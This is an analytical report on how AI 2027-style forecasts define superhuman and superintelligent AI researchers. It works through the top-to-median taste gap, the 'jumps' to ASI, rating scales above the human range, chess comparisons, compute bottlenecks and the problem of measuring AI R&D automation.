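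The extra Earths don't fit the rest of the forecast well either. On the forecast's lognormal curve, if a company's best researcher is one in 1,000, the best from a thousand such companies would have about twice that person's taste, and the best from a million would have about three times as much. With a power-law tail, the multiples would be about 4 and 14, so the estimate of ten times requires a much heavier tail than the lognormal curve used in the forecast's calculations.

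Even a reliable estimate of the human ceiling wouldn't determine where a forecaster should place a milestone. One could define a SIAR as an AI better than any possible human, and that might be a good definition, but it would make the multiple unnecessary.

The December definition gives some reason to prefer two gaps to one, though the group doesn't mention it. At a company of 1,000, a SIAR one gap above the best researcher would be as good as the best researcher in 3 billion. A very large population could include such a person. A SIAR two gaps above would be as good as the best in 10²⁰, which is far more people than have ever lived. So two gaps would put the SIAR beyond any human we could expect to meet, as would three, if ability follows the assumed curve that far.

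### One, two and three gaps in the 2025 forecast

The table uses the April formulas, with only their median inputs and no random simulation, to show what difference the multiple makes. The last column assumes that people would need 25 years, the top of the forecasters' 80% interval, instead of 5 to get from an automated median researcher to a SAR.

| Gaps above the best researcher | SIAR's taste, in top researchers | Human-only years from SAR to SIAR | Progress multiplier at SIAR | Calendar years from SAR to SIAR | Calendar years if median to SAR takes 25 human-only years |
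|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 7.5 | 81 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 19 | 264 | 0.29 | 6 |
| 3 | 34 | 36 | 858 | 0.39 | 16 |

(The published multiplier for two gaps is the rounded figure of 250.)

In the median case, moving from one gap to three makes the SIAR more than ten times as good and requires almost five times as much research, but delays it by only two and a half months. In the slow case, the same change delays it by 14 years.

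The difference comes from two growth rates. Crossing each gap multiplies the total research done so far by a fixed factor, which is 1.5 in the median case, so each gap needs 1.5 times as much new research as the one before. The AIs also speed up by a factor of 3.25 per gap, so they cross each gap in a little under half the time the previous one took. In the slow case, each gap needs 3.5 times as much new research as the last, so it takes slightly longer to cross even though the AIs are faster.

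The two rates are equal when people would need 22.5 years to get from the median researcher to the SAR. If they would need less time than that, each further gap takes less time than the last, and if they would need more, each takes longer. Under the forecasters' distribution, the chance that people would need more than 22.5 years is about 12%.

### A side effect of moving the milestone

These growth rates don't fully explain the last column. If each gap takes 3.5 times as much research as the one before, and the research goes 3.25 times as fast, each gap should take only 8% longer. But the times in the table rise from 2 years to 6 to 16.

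The rest of the increase comes from how the forecast raises the multiplier between milestones, by equal ratios over equal amounts of research. When two milestones are far apart, most of the research between them comes near the end, so the multiplier stays low for too long. In the slow case with three gaps, the first gap takes only 6% of the research. At the end of that gap, the forecast gives the AI a multiplier of 31, although an AI one gap above the best human should have 81.

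As a result, the forecast date for the same AI depends on where the forecaster puts the next milestone, which it shouldn't. In the slow case, an AI one gap above the best human arrives after 2.1 years if the SIAR is defined at that level, and after 3.2 years if the SIAR is defined two gaps higher.

Calculating one gap at a time avoids this problem. In the slow case, the waits for one, two and three gaps are 2.1, 4.3 and 6.7 years. In the median case they are 2.1, 3.1 and 3.5 months, so putting the SIAR two gaps above the best human instead of one delays it by only about a month. Each further gap adds so much less time than the one before that the AI would cross any number of gaps in under four months. That can't be right for large numbers of gaps, because the formulas put no limit on intelligence, but the multiple still matters little under the April medians.

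The multiple matters much more in the December model. In its median case, the doublings of taste slow down, so each gap takes about 40% longer than the one before. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes three months, the company has its SIAR after 15 months. This would be 6 months if the SIAR were defined as one gap above the best human, and 27 if it were three. At the April rate, the range is only 5 to 8 months. The choice of multiple therefore matters more for someone who expects progress to slow down after the SAR.

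### Measuring the distance to ASI in jumps

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the double gap as a unit for measuring the distance from SIAR to ASI. One unit, which they call a jump, is the distance from SAR to SIAR, or two top-to-median gaps. Their median estimate is 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. This estimate could turn out to be wrong, whereas the multiple of two is part of the definition of SIAR.

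Steve Newman, who wrote the critique about Amdahl's Law, said he couldn't interpret the argument for this part of the forecast. Lifland then explained in the comments that he had added two distances.

The first distance exists because an ASI has to beat the best human by twice the gap between the top and median researchers in a whole field, and the field's median researcher is weaker than the company's. Suppose the field's median researcher is only as good as the company's worst, who is one company gap below the company's median. The field's gap is then two company gaps, so an ASI has to be four company gaps above the best human. A SIAR is already two company gaps above, so two more remain, which is one jump. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the field's median researcher is a bit better than the company's worst, and Lifland put this distance at 0.75 of a jump.

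He added half a jump for getting from AI research to every other cognitive task, which brought the total to 1.25. He then raised it to 1.5 because he expects the returns to research to fall over time.

The first distance of 0.75 jumps implies that the company's median researcher has only 2.4 times the taste of the field's median, not 3 to 10 times. The higher ratios would make that distance 0.93 to 1.95 jumps. Before the final adjustment, the human-only time from SIAR to ASI would then be 74 to 213 years, compared with 59 years for Lifland's 1.25 jumps.

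The half jump for generality is harder to check. When a reader called this step under-argued, one of the forecasters gave two reasons for it. An AI that can manage long research projects in many situations probably has skills that carry over to other work, and an AI that learns from very little data can quickly pick up whatever a new job requires. He agreed the forecast hadn't justified the step thoroughly and said they "didn't get around to it".

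Both reasons are plausible, but neither helps convert generality into a number of gaps between AI researchers. The size of the half jump also depends on the arbitrary two. If a SIAR were only one gap above the best human, half a jump would be half a gap, and if it were three gaps above, half a jump would be one and a half. How well research skills transfer to law or accounting doesn't depend on where the SIAR is placed, so a careful forecaster who changed the multiple would have to revise this guess too.

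If the forecaster kept the number of jumps at 1.5, changing the multiple would have a large effect. With the median inputs, people would need 19 years to get from SIAR to ASI if the multiple were one, 80 if it were two and 263 if it were three. (The published median for two is 95 years because it comes from the full simulation.) The uncertainty in the number of jumps has a much larger effect. With the multiple fixed at two, 0.3 jumps would take people 9 years and 7.5 jumps nearly 15,000.

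The forecasters also seem to count the falling returns twice. They first use them to raise the number of jumps from 1.25 to 1.5. Then, when they estimate how much faster research goes with an ASI than with a SIAR, they calculate an 18-fold increase from 1.25 jumps and lower it to 8-fold for the same reason. Falling returns mean that reaching a given ability takes more research, but it isn't clear why they should also make an AI with that ability less useful.

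### Jumps to TED-AI

The group's December model uses a similar unit for TED-AI. A reader who discussed the model with Lifland posted a summary under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the December announcement. The summary lists the number of "median-to-top-human jumps above SAR needed to reach TED-AI" among the inputs that could make the time from AC to ASI longer than six and a half years. Each jump is one gap instead of two.

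The number of jumps to TED-AI is a guess about how closely general ability follows research ability, and informed people could easily disagree about it. A commenter on Newman's post expected a SAR to arrive at about the same time as an AI that could do any remote job not requiring vision, which implies roughly zero jumps to TED-AI. In April, Lifland allowed half a jump for generality, which is one top-to-median gap. Using that figure would put TED-AI one jump above the SAR, or at about 200 times the effective compute.

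### Guesses in series

Newman's main objection is that the forecast depends on many intuitive leaps, most of which build on earlier ones. Where they could, the forecasters estimated a quantity in several ways, as they did for the SAR's progress multiplier, and such estimates can be checked against each other. But when each estimate starts from the one before, an early error carries through to the end. Newman concluded that we should be substantially less confident in the final result than in any single step. He praised the forecast as thorough, but found it impossible to change his views much on the basis of "this concatenation of intuitive leaps".

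Dating the step from SIAR to ASI, for example, means accepting four estimates, which are the size of the first distance, the half jump for generality, the adjustment for falling returns and the progress multiplier. Suppose each of these could be wrong by a factor of two, and the final answer is their product. The answer could be wrong by about a factor of four if the errors are independent, since they would partly cancel, or by a factor of 16 if they are all in the same direction.

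The errors could be in the same direction, because Kokotajlo and Lifland each chose some of the inputs and didn't have time to make independent estimates of all of them. Lifland told AXRP that he got some of the human-only times by starting from Kokotajlo's ideas and roughly extrapolating to further milestones. An optimistic estimate of the first step would have influenced the later estimates.

The forecasters accept much of this. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the April forecast, saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment and that this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They say that only some of the newer model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses" that readers can change.

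Lifland replied to Newman that the forecasts, though very flawed, still seemed better than any evidence or intuition he had relied on before. In the three years before the exchange, his median date for human-level general AI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031. That change is a fair reason to distrust unaided intuition. But the progress that changed his mind was toward the human range, and the guesses Newman objected to are mostly about what happens above it.

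## Whether the scale holds above the best human

The top-to-median gap describes people, but the definition uses it to place an AI two gaps above the best of them, where there is nobody to compare it with. The forecasts assume that each of those gaps multiplies taste by as much as the first, so that a SIAR has 14 times the best researcher's taste if the gap is 3.7. If that is wrong, an AI could meet the definition and be much less useful than the forecasts expect, or much more. (Calculations without a named source are this report's own.)

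### Ranks and distances

Geologists rank minerals by hardness on the Mohs scale, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Each mineral scratches those below it. Corundum, at 9, is about twice as hard as topaz, at 8, but diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. The Mohs scale is ordinal, so its numbers give only the order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal differences in the quantity measured. Heating a litre of water from 10 to 20 degrees takes almost exactly as much energy as heating it from 20 to 30.

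A ranking of researchers is ordinal too. The December 2025 definition converts ranks into SDs, but equal steps in SDs need not be equal steps in research value. Suppose that at two companies the researcher at the 84th percentile has 1.5 times the median's taste, and that the one at the 97.7th has 1.6 times at the first company and 15 times at the second. The formula scores these researchers at one and two SDs at both companies, because it uses only their ranks. To convert SDs into research value, the AI Futures Project has to assume separately that each SD multiplies taste by about 1.53.

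Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares two scales for converting effective compute into ability relative to humans. On the first, ten times more effective compute makes an AI's level of ability 20 times rarer among humans. On the second, it adds 1.2 standard deviations. The post's current guess is the second, because the first seems to underestimate the gains near the top of the human range and beyond it.

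The two scales nearly agree within the human range. Going from the median researcher to the best of 1,000 takes about 2.1 tenfold increases in effective compute on the rarity scale and 2.6 on the SD scale. Going from there to a SIAR, at one in 10²⁰, takes 13 more on the rarity scale and 5 more on the SD scale. Forethought puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, so at that pace the second step would take 13 years on the rarity scale and 5 on the SD scale. Data on human researchers would do little to settle which scale is right, because the scales diverge only above the human range.

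### Nine standard deviations

The reader who summarised the December model under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* was Thomas Kwa of METR, who mentions the summary in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa had talked to the forecasters for about an hour at their office. He doubted that their curve applied so far up, and wrote that he had "no idea" whether someone 9 SDs above the human median could find 3.7^(9/3), or about 50, times better research ideas. (Nine SDs is roughly the SIAR's score.)

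Lifland replied that the model caps taste, so taste grows more slowly than the exponential as AIs approach the limits of intelligence, but that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. He also cited the group's survey of 12 people, which he told readers to take with "a huge grain of salt". The group had calculated how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher, and divided that by the rise per SD between the median and the top researcher. This ratio is 1 if every SD multiplies taste by the same factor. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

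Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Moving the top researcher from one in 1,000 to one in 100 shortens the distance from the 90th percentile to the top by 42%, but the distance from the median to the top by only 25%. The same answers should therefore give a ratio about 30% higher for the smaller population, but Lifland reports a slightly lower one. He doesn't explain the conversion in his comment, so the survey is at best evidence that the steps are roughly equal.

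Even a reliable ratio of 1.01 would not determine the shape of the upper part of the curve. The table shows the ratio the survey should find under each of the four taste curves considered earlier. All four give the best of 1,000 researchers 3.7 times the median researcher's taste.

| Assumed distribution of taste | Taste at the 90th percentile, in medians | Expected survey ratio | SIAR's taste, in medians |
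|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bell curve | 2.12 | 0.73 | 9.1 |
| Exponential tail | 1.70 | 1.02 | 21 |
| Lognormal | 1.72 | 1.00 | 51 |
| Power-law tail | 1.40 | 1.27 | 14,000 |

A ratio near 1 counts against the ordinary bell curve and the power law. It can't be used to tell the exponential tail from the lognormal, because the two differ by only about 1% at the 90th percentile, and nobody can judge a colleague's taste that precisely. At the SIAR, though, they differ by a factor of about 2.4. So the survey gives some support to equal steps between a good researcher and the best one, but none to equal steps beyond the best, which Kwa had asked about.

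Kwa's own model does not use the scale. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and leaves out any research taste beyond the planning that goes with coding. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most of its simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. A forecaster can therefore expect enormous change without assuming anything about people 9 SDs above the median. But the model covers only the period up to the SAR, so anyone who wants a date for the SIAR has to adopt some scale above the human range.

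### The case for headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments, leaving aside how well it carried them out. They see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range and no reason to believe people are near the limits of general intelligence.

With a taste gap of 3.25, a thousandfold improvement is almost six gaps, and the SIAR is only two gaps above the best human. The forecasters could have overestimated the ceiling by a factor of 90, and the SIAR would still be below it.

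Kokotajlo and Lifland's first reason is fairly weak, because taste might rise steadily up to the best person anyone has met and flatten soon afterwards. They acknowledge the difficulty, comparing forecasters to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand, then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. They still use a Lindy-style argument to estimate how far taste extends beyond the human range.

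A better reason is that AIs need not resemble people. Designers can change an AI's size, architecture and way of learning, and human brains occupy a tiny part of that range. A person may see the results of a few hundred serious experiments in a career, while an AI could learn from every experiment its company has ever run. This argument doesn't depend on extrapolating from differences among human researchers, but it also doesn't show how much better the AI's choices would be.

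Forethought measures the room for improvement by software efficiency instead. It estimates that AI software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AIs take over AI research, before reaching effective limits. Learning as efficiently as humans do would account for a factor of about 10⁴, and improvements such as better data and better learning algorithms would account for the rest. Forethought says its estimate of the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork.

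A forecaster has to choose a scale before deciding whether there is room for a SIAR. At the December model's median of 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase, the step from SAR to SIAR takes 4.6 factors of ten, which fits within even the low estimate. At Redwood Research's rarity rate, it would take 13 factors of ten, and software alone would reach the SIAR only if the true limit were near the top of Forethought's range.

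Some arguments for a ceiling concern levels far above the SIAR. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that an IQ of 3,000 may be physically out of reach even for a civilisation that used the entire output of a star. That score is 193 SDs above average, about twenty times the SIAR's distance above the median researcher.

### The case for a ceiling

A ceiling could matter much sooner if the outcomes of experiments are hard to predict. Suppose a team has a list of 100 possible experiments whose values are lognormally distributed, so that each standard deviation multiplies the value by 2.72. The best experiment on the list is typically worth about 12 times as much as the median one. If the best human researcher's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, on a logarithmic scale, that researcher will typically pick an experiment worth about 3.5 times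 the median. An AI with perfect foresight, choosing from the same list, would typically pick one worth only about 3.5 times as much as the researcher's choice.

People run experiments because they don't know what will happen, so perfect foresight is also impossible. If nobody's forecasts could have a correlation with actual results above 0.8, the AI's advantage would fall to about 2.1 times. Both figures are well below the SIAR's 14.

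The AI could do better by thinking of better experiments. With 10,000 candidates and perfect foresight, it would pick one worth about 47 average experiments, or 13 times the human's choice. With a correlation of 0.8, its pick would be worth about 6 times the human's choice. In this example, even an AI with perfect foresight needs a list a hundred times as long to get close to the SIAR's level, and one with realistic judgement needs an even longer list.

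These numbers are invented, and they depend heavily on how unequal experiments are. If each SD multiplied value by 7.4 instead of 2.72, every ratio above would be squared, and perfect foresight would give a twelvefold advantage on the original list of 100. The case for headroom is strongest if a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest. Deep learning gives some reason to think they are, because a handful of ideas, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, mattered far more than most.

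Returns can also hit a ceiling when ideas differ greatly in value. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers someone who divides thinking time among many lines of inquiry and can roughly tell which are promising. If the lines' promise ranges over many orders of magnitude, a few of them account for nearly all the value, and working through the rest brings only bounded progress towards the best possible result.

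Some research tasks also have a best answer. Once someone has found the best learning rate for a training run, a more gifted researcher can't find a better one. Noise is another limit, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. Good taste can reduce the number of questions a company needs to ask, but it can't make a noisy measurement precise.

Compute may set a lower limit than any of these. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which thinking can only partly replace compute. With Epoch AI's value for how easily one replaces the other, software progress could go at most six times as fast as today if compute stayed fixed, even with unlimited thinking. Other economic estimates put the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace. All of these are below the SIAR's progress multiplier of 250.

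Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, however slow the rest of the research process is. On this view, better taste makes each chip-hour more productive, so the formula's limit doesn't apply to taste. That seems right about good researchers, who save compute by not running bad experiments. But it leaves open how much more valuable the experiments can get.

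### Discoveries people could never make

Kokotajlo and Lifland raise a further problem with their own scale. They expect AIs eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees could not. Humans could not match the AIs' discoveries in any amount of time, so the progress multiplier would be infinite.

They say they aren't sure how to handle this. They suggest reading a very large multiplier, such as 1,000,000, as a mixture of fields where AIs are 1,000 times faster, fields where AIs are much faster still, and fields where the multiplier is infinite. That may be a reasonable way to picture such an AI, but 1,000,000 isn't the average of those multipliers, because any ordinary average that includes infinity is infinite.

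One solution is to count only progress that people could have made eventually. The April forecast does this implicitly for the SIAR, because its human-only time of 19 years assumes that people could build one without AI help. If they couldn't, there would be no finite number of years to divide by the multiplier, and the method would give no date.

Counting how many top researchers an AI is worth leads to the same problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top computer programs. If an AI has an idea that none of a thousand top researchers would ever have had, no number of them is equivalent to the AI. A score in SDs avoids this problem because a rank requires only that the AI be better, but it doesn't measure how much the idea is worth.

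### Chess as a test

Chess engines are already far better than the best human, and similar systems rate engines and humans. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. Carlsen, the highest-rated player, is rated about 2,840, and the median grandmaster roughly 2,500. The top-to-median gap is therefore about 340 points, and the chess equivalent of a SIAR would be two gaps above Carlsen, at about 3,520.

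Leading engines such as Stockfish are rated around 3,650 on engine testers' lists. That is 2.4 gaps above Carlsen, so by this rule they are superintelligent chess players. If the median grandmaster is really at 2,450, though, the threshold rises to 3,620 and they only just pass. Engine and human ratings also aren't strictly comparable, because engines get theirs from playing one another, often on varying hardware and with time limits unlike those in human tournaments, and hardly ever play top grandmasters on equal terms.

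The example shows that machines can reach a level two gaps above the best human. But it is only one example, and people remember it because the machines did so well.

Chess also shows that equal steps on a scale can differ greatly in value. A player one gap (340 points) above Carlsen would score 88% against him, compared with 50% for an equal player. A second gap would raise that to 98%, and a third to 99.7%. Research has no maximum score of this kind, so another gap in taste may be worth much more than another gap in chess, but a forecaster can't determine whether it is from a rating scale alone.

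Testers can extend chess ratings far above the human range because each new engine can play thousands of games against slightly weaker ones, whose predecessors played people. The rules stay the same, a game takes hours at most, and everyone agrees who won. In AI research, a good decision may take months to show results, and nobody can go back to the same starting point to see how another researcher would have done.

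Existing tests of taste often rely on human opinion. For Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. This makes the human standard more reliable, but an AI with better taste than all of them would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which papers collect citations, which also depends on what human researchers notice. Its developers suspect that this rate is a flawed proxy.

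*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* places AIs on a bell curve by rarity, much as the December definition does. It also cites Lizka's objection that benchmark scores rarely have natural units and Gabriel Alfour's objection that there is no coherent IQ for AI. Lizka's is more relevant here, because a unit defined without reference to people would still work after AIs surpass the best human.

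Money is one such unit. METR (2026) proposes measuring an AI's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human researchers become better value than the AI. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An AI that was better value at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, so the horizon also cannot measure how far an AI surpasses the best human, but the AI's improvement per dollar would still be measurable.

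Hours of compute could work the same way, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of taste. An AI with 14 times the best researcher's taste should get as far in one hour of compute as that researcher gets in 14. To check this, testers would need the best researcher at a frontier company to take part, and tasks with enough room for improvement. If the best human result is within a few per cent of the fastest possible training run, a SIAR and a much weaker AI would get almost the same score.

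## What the definition leaves out, and what other definitions capture

The top-to-median gap compares individual researchers, but a company's progress also depends on how many researchers it has, how fast they work, how differently they think and who directs whom. Two companies could each have an AI two gaps above their best researcher and still advance at very different rates. (Calculations without a named source are this report's own.)

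### Speed, copies and compute budgets

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project dropped the thirtyfold requirements for speed and numbers. It instead gave the SAR and the SIAR budgets of 1% of the company's compute for research taste and 5% for coding. The coding budget is larger because companies use more human labour for coding than for choosing experiments.

As a result, the same name covers very different workforces. If OpenBrain would otherwise have 1,700 researchers, April's SAR does the work of about 1.5 million top researchers (1,700 × 30 × 30), while December's has to match only 1,700. The December budgets also add up to 6% of compute instead of 5%, so December's SAR can use about 1,080 times as much compute for the same amount of work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to run a given AI workload falls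 at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, an AI that only just met the December requirement would take five more years to meet April's, with no change in its taste. Automated research would probably shorten the wait, but a forecast date for "the SAR" still means little unless the forecaster says which version it refers to.

A budget lets the company run a few fast agents or many slow ones, but speed matters in its own right when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If an AI takes two weeks to interpret a result, extra copies may not get the next experiment started any sooner. Kokotajlo says he wants to think more about these serial bottlenecks, because the December model assumes that progress depends mainly on compute for experiments.

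Both versions express the budget as a share of the company's compute, so a company with ten times as many chips can qualify with an AI that needs ten times as much compute to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept compute out of their measure of skill, but the budget makes the definition depend on it anyway. The December version limits the problem by setting the hypothetical in a present-day company.

### Copies with the same blind spots

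An AI can have the breadth of expertise that April's definition requires and still make the same mistake in every copy. Suppose ten researchers check a flawed experiment, and each has a 70% chance of noticing the flaw. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss it in about one of every 170,000 such experiments. If the ten are copies of one AI that either sees this kind of flaw or doesn't, all ten will miss it 30% of the time, as often as a single copy would.

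Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this when they estimate how much a SAR speeds up research. They "wildly guess" that the loss of diversity multiplies research speed by between 0.28 and 0.95. (Their summary table gives 0.25 for the low end.) The middle of that range is about a half, which lowers their estimated speedup from about 52 to 26. The ends of the range would give 15 or 50. For the superhuman coder, they guess a milder factor of 0.8 to 1 and note that the coders could still consult the human staff.

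They don't apply the discount to their other main estimate, which starts from interviews about an imaginary company where every employee has 30 fast copies. That company keeps all the variety of its original staff, but a SAR workforce consists mostly of copies of one AI, so the same discount should apply here. With a factor of a half, the interview method gives about 12 instead of 24, and the two methods no longer agree closely.

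The penalty may be smaller than a half, because a company can train specialists or start its agents from different assumptions. Genewein and colleagues also point out that identical AIs can share what they learn directly, for instance by averaging the updates to their networks, whereas a human researcher who learns that a method fails has to explain it to everyone else. Nobody has measured how the penalty and this advantage balance out in a research company, and the SIAR definition accounts for neither.

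### Who sets the direction

In the December model, a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. On the group's lognormal curve, the best of 1,000 people has 3.7 times the median taste, and the average is 1.09 times the median. Replacing everyone with SARs would therefore make the company's taste 3.4 times better.

Real companies don't give everyone an equal say. If the top tenth of researchers choose all the experiments, the company's taste is already 2.1 times the median researcher's, and SARs improve it only 1.7 times. If the best researcher decides everything, SARs don't improve taste, though they may still be faster and more numerous. April's forecast was closer to the middle case, because it assumed that a real staff is halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between an all-median staff and an all-best one. How the say is divided doesn't affect the step from SAR to SIAR, which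 is always 14-fold, but it changes how much better a SIAR is than the company it replaces, from 46 times if everyone has an equal say to 14 times if the best researcher decides everything.

Having more researchers can also improve a group's taste, because a larger group can debate each experiment at length, watch it as it runs, and stop it once another would be more useful. In the estimate of 417 that they set aside as too high, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a SAR workforce's taste would improve 1.5 to 5 times from better individual judgement and 2 to 8 times from having more researchers. If those guesses are even roughly right, a huge workforce one gap above the best human could choose better experiments than a small one two gaps above, although only the small one would have the taste of a SIAR.

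### Which activities count as AI research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of a job still takes as long as before, the whole job can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argued that the AI 2027 forecast overlooks many parts of AI research that could limit its speed in this way. People at AI companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and make informal judgements about how a model behaves.

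In the comments, Newman imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AIs were hardly better than people at ten of them, progress could be at most 100 times faster, well short of the 250 times that the forecast gives a SIAR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered that April's SAR works thirty times faster than people by definition. Even if it is no better than a person at those ten activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit to 3,000. That is a good answer for the April definition but less helpful for the December one, which no longer requires any particular speed.

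Much of the disagreement was about what a SAR is. Greenblatt thought it would have to be better than humans at basically everything except vision. He later softened this to being competitive with top experts at almost everything and better at the central parts of AI research. Newman wrote that he "would never have guessed that was the intended interpretation". He called "superhuman AI researcher" a very bad term for something so broad, and asked whether a SAR would need to be a superhuman novelist to improve a model's fiction. Greenblatt said no, because the people who improve a model's writing today needn't be great writers.

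Lifland's answer was narrower. He said the term should cover everything that researchers and engineers currently do inside AI companies to make AIs better at AI research, and he was inclined to treat data collection separately. He admitted he hadn't put much effort into defining the boundary. He considered the boundary less important than Newman did, because he saw taste as the key skill and expected it to carry over fairly well between domains.

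Newman's best argument is that the forecast is hard to defend whether a SAR's job is defined broadly or narrowly. If a SAR must be able to do everything needed to build a better model, he thinks 1.5 to 10 years is too short for people to get there from a superhuman coder. If it only has to do the work of a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning, the remaining work will slow the company down, and the multipliers should be smaller. Greenblatt avoids this problem because he thinks expertise outside machine learning and software is almost never important for building more capable AI, apart from getting data from people. Newman said he knew almost nothing about what the work involves in practice and would have to ask people who do it.

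Another commenter divided the work into algorithms, engineering, data, safety, products and physical infrastructure. Infrastructure work involves buildings, power supplies and broken cables, so a SIAR could choose perfect experiments and still have to wait for a technician to replace a failed chip.

In December the AI Futures Project modeled the researcher's job as two skills, coding and taste. This keeps the model manageable but leaves out any work that doesn't fit either skill. It leaves out persuading a cloud provider to release ten thousand chips a month early, for example, though judging whether an evaluation measures the right thing could arguably count as taste.

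### Uneven ability

A single score is most misleading for an AI that is very good at some parts of the job and poor at others. Suppose research consists of proposing experiments and interpreting the results, and the value of the work is the product of the two skills. An AI 3.7 times as good as the best human at both is worth about 14 top researchers, which is enough for a SIAR. An AI that is 140 times as good as the best human at proposing experiments but a tenth as good at interpreting results gets the same score. But if misreading a result makes the whole experiment worthless, the second AI may be less useful than a graduate student.

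Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI's strengths to largely make up for its weaknesses. They argue, for example, that better-chosen experiments speed up research however slow the rest of it is. Greenblatt reads the milestones more strictly. He takes each one to describe the AI's weakest skill among those that could hold up the work, so the lopsided AI above would not even be a SAR. Lifland allowed that a SAR might be worse than humans at a few activities, as long as it wasn't much worse. The published definitions are compatible with all these views.

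Unevenness would matter little if AIs' abilities evened out as they improved, and in the same exchange Lifland gave a reason to expect this. Companies can train an AI on short coding tasks by checking whether the code works, but a coding project that takes people months has few intermediate results that a program can check. Training an AI for such a project should then be about as hard as training one for vaguer work of the same length, so AIs' coding ability shouldn't get far ahead of their other abilities.

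The evidence from 2026 mostly points the other way. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Work like this can be checked with a proof checker or a set of tests. The translation took far less time than people would have needed, but it isn't a clean test of Lifland's argument, because each piece of the new program could be checked against the old one. There is no such check for choosing a research direction, which is the skill that defines the SIAR.

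### No test for two gaps

A company that believed it had built a SIAR would have no agreed way to check. P-Zero Research's test of taste comes closest, but the meaning of the best AI's score of 2.3 depends on who the human experts were. If the experts on each task were two typical researchers from a frontier company, the better of them would have about 1.3 times the company median's taste. The AI would then have 2.9 times the median's taste, not far below a SAR's 3.7. If frontier researchers instead have three times the experts' taste, the AI is about as good as the company's median researcher, and if they have ten times the experts' taste, it is far worse. A SIAR would score about 40 in the first case, 120 in the second and 400 in the third.

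The AI Futures Project has had to estimate taste, or skill at choosing experiments, indirectly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo explained that the group picked a length of coding task and guessed what level of taste went with it. As a check, he looked at the point in his model where AI made coding about ten times faster. The AI at that point had the taste of a median company researcher, which he thought "sounds about right". He would have preferred to extrapolate from regular studies of how much AI speeds up coding, but nobody had run enough of them.

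He also worried that METR would have almost given up measuring task lengths by 2027, because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and to test on people. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much of their research companies have automated. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A company could report that share every quarter, and a rise would show that people were becoming less important to the work. But once the company no longer needed human researchers, the share would not measure how much better than them the AI had become.

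### Percentiles and groups of experts

Older definitions measure AIs only up to the level of the best human. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) grades AIs by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "Competent" AI reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The scheme doesn't require choosing a multiple or assuming how human ability is distributed. But it gives an AI slightly better than the best researcher the same grade as one worth 14 such researchers.

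Genewein and colleagues extend the scale by comparing an AI with a large group of people instead of a better person. Their ASI must outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must work at least ten times faster. It has to beat the best that any group could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a large team. The comparison therefore includes teamwork, diversity and numbers, which the original definition omits.

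The experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, so without a fixed date the human standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

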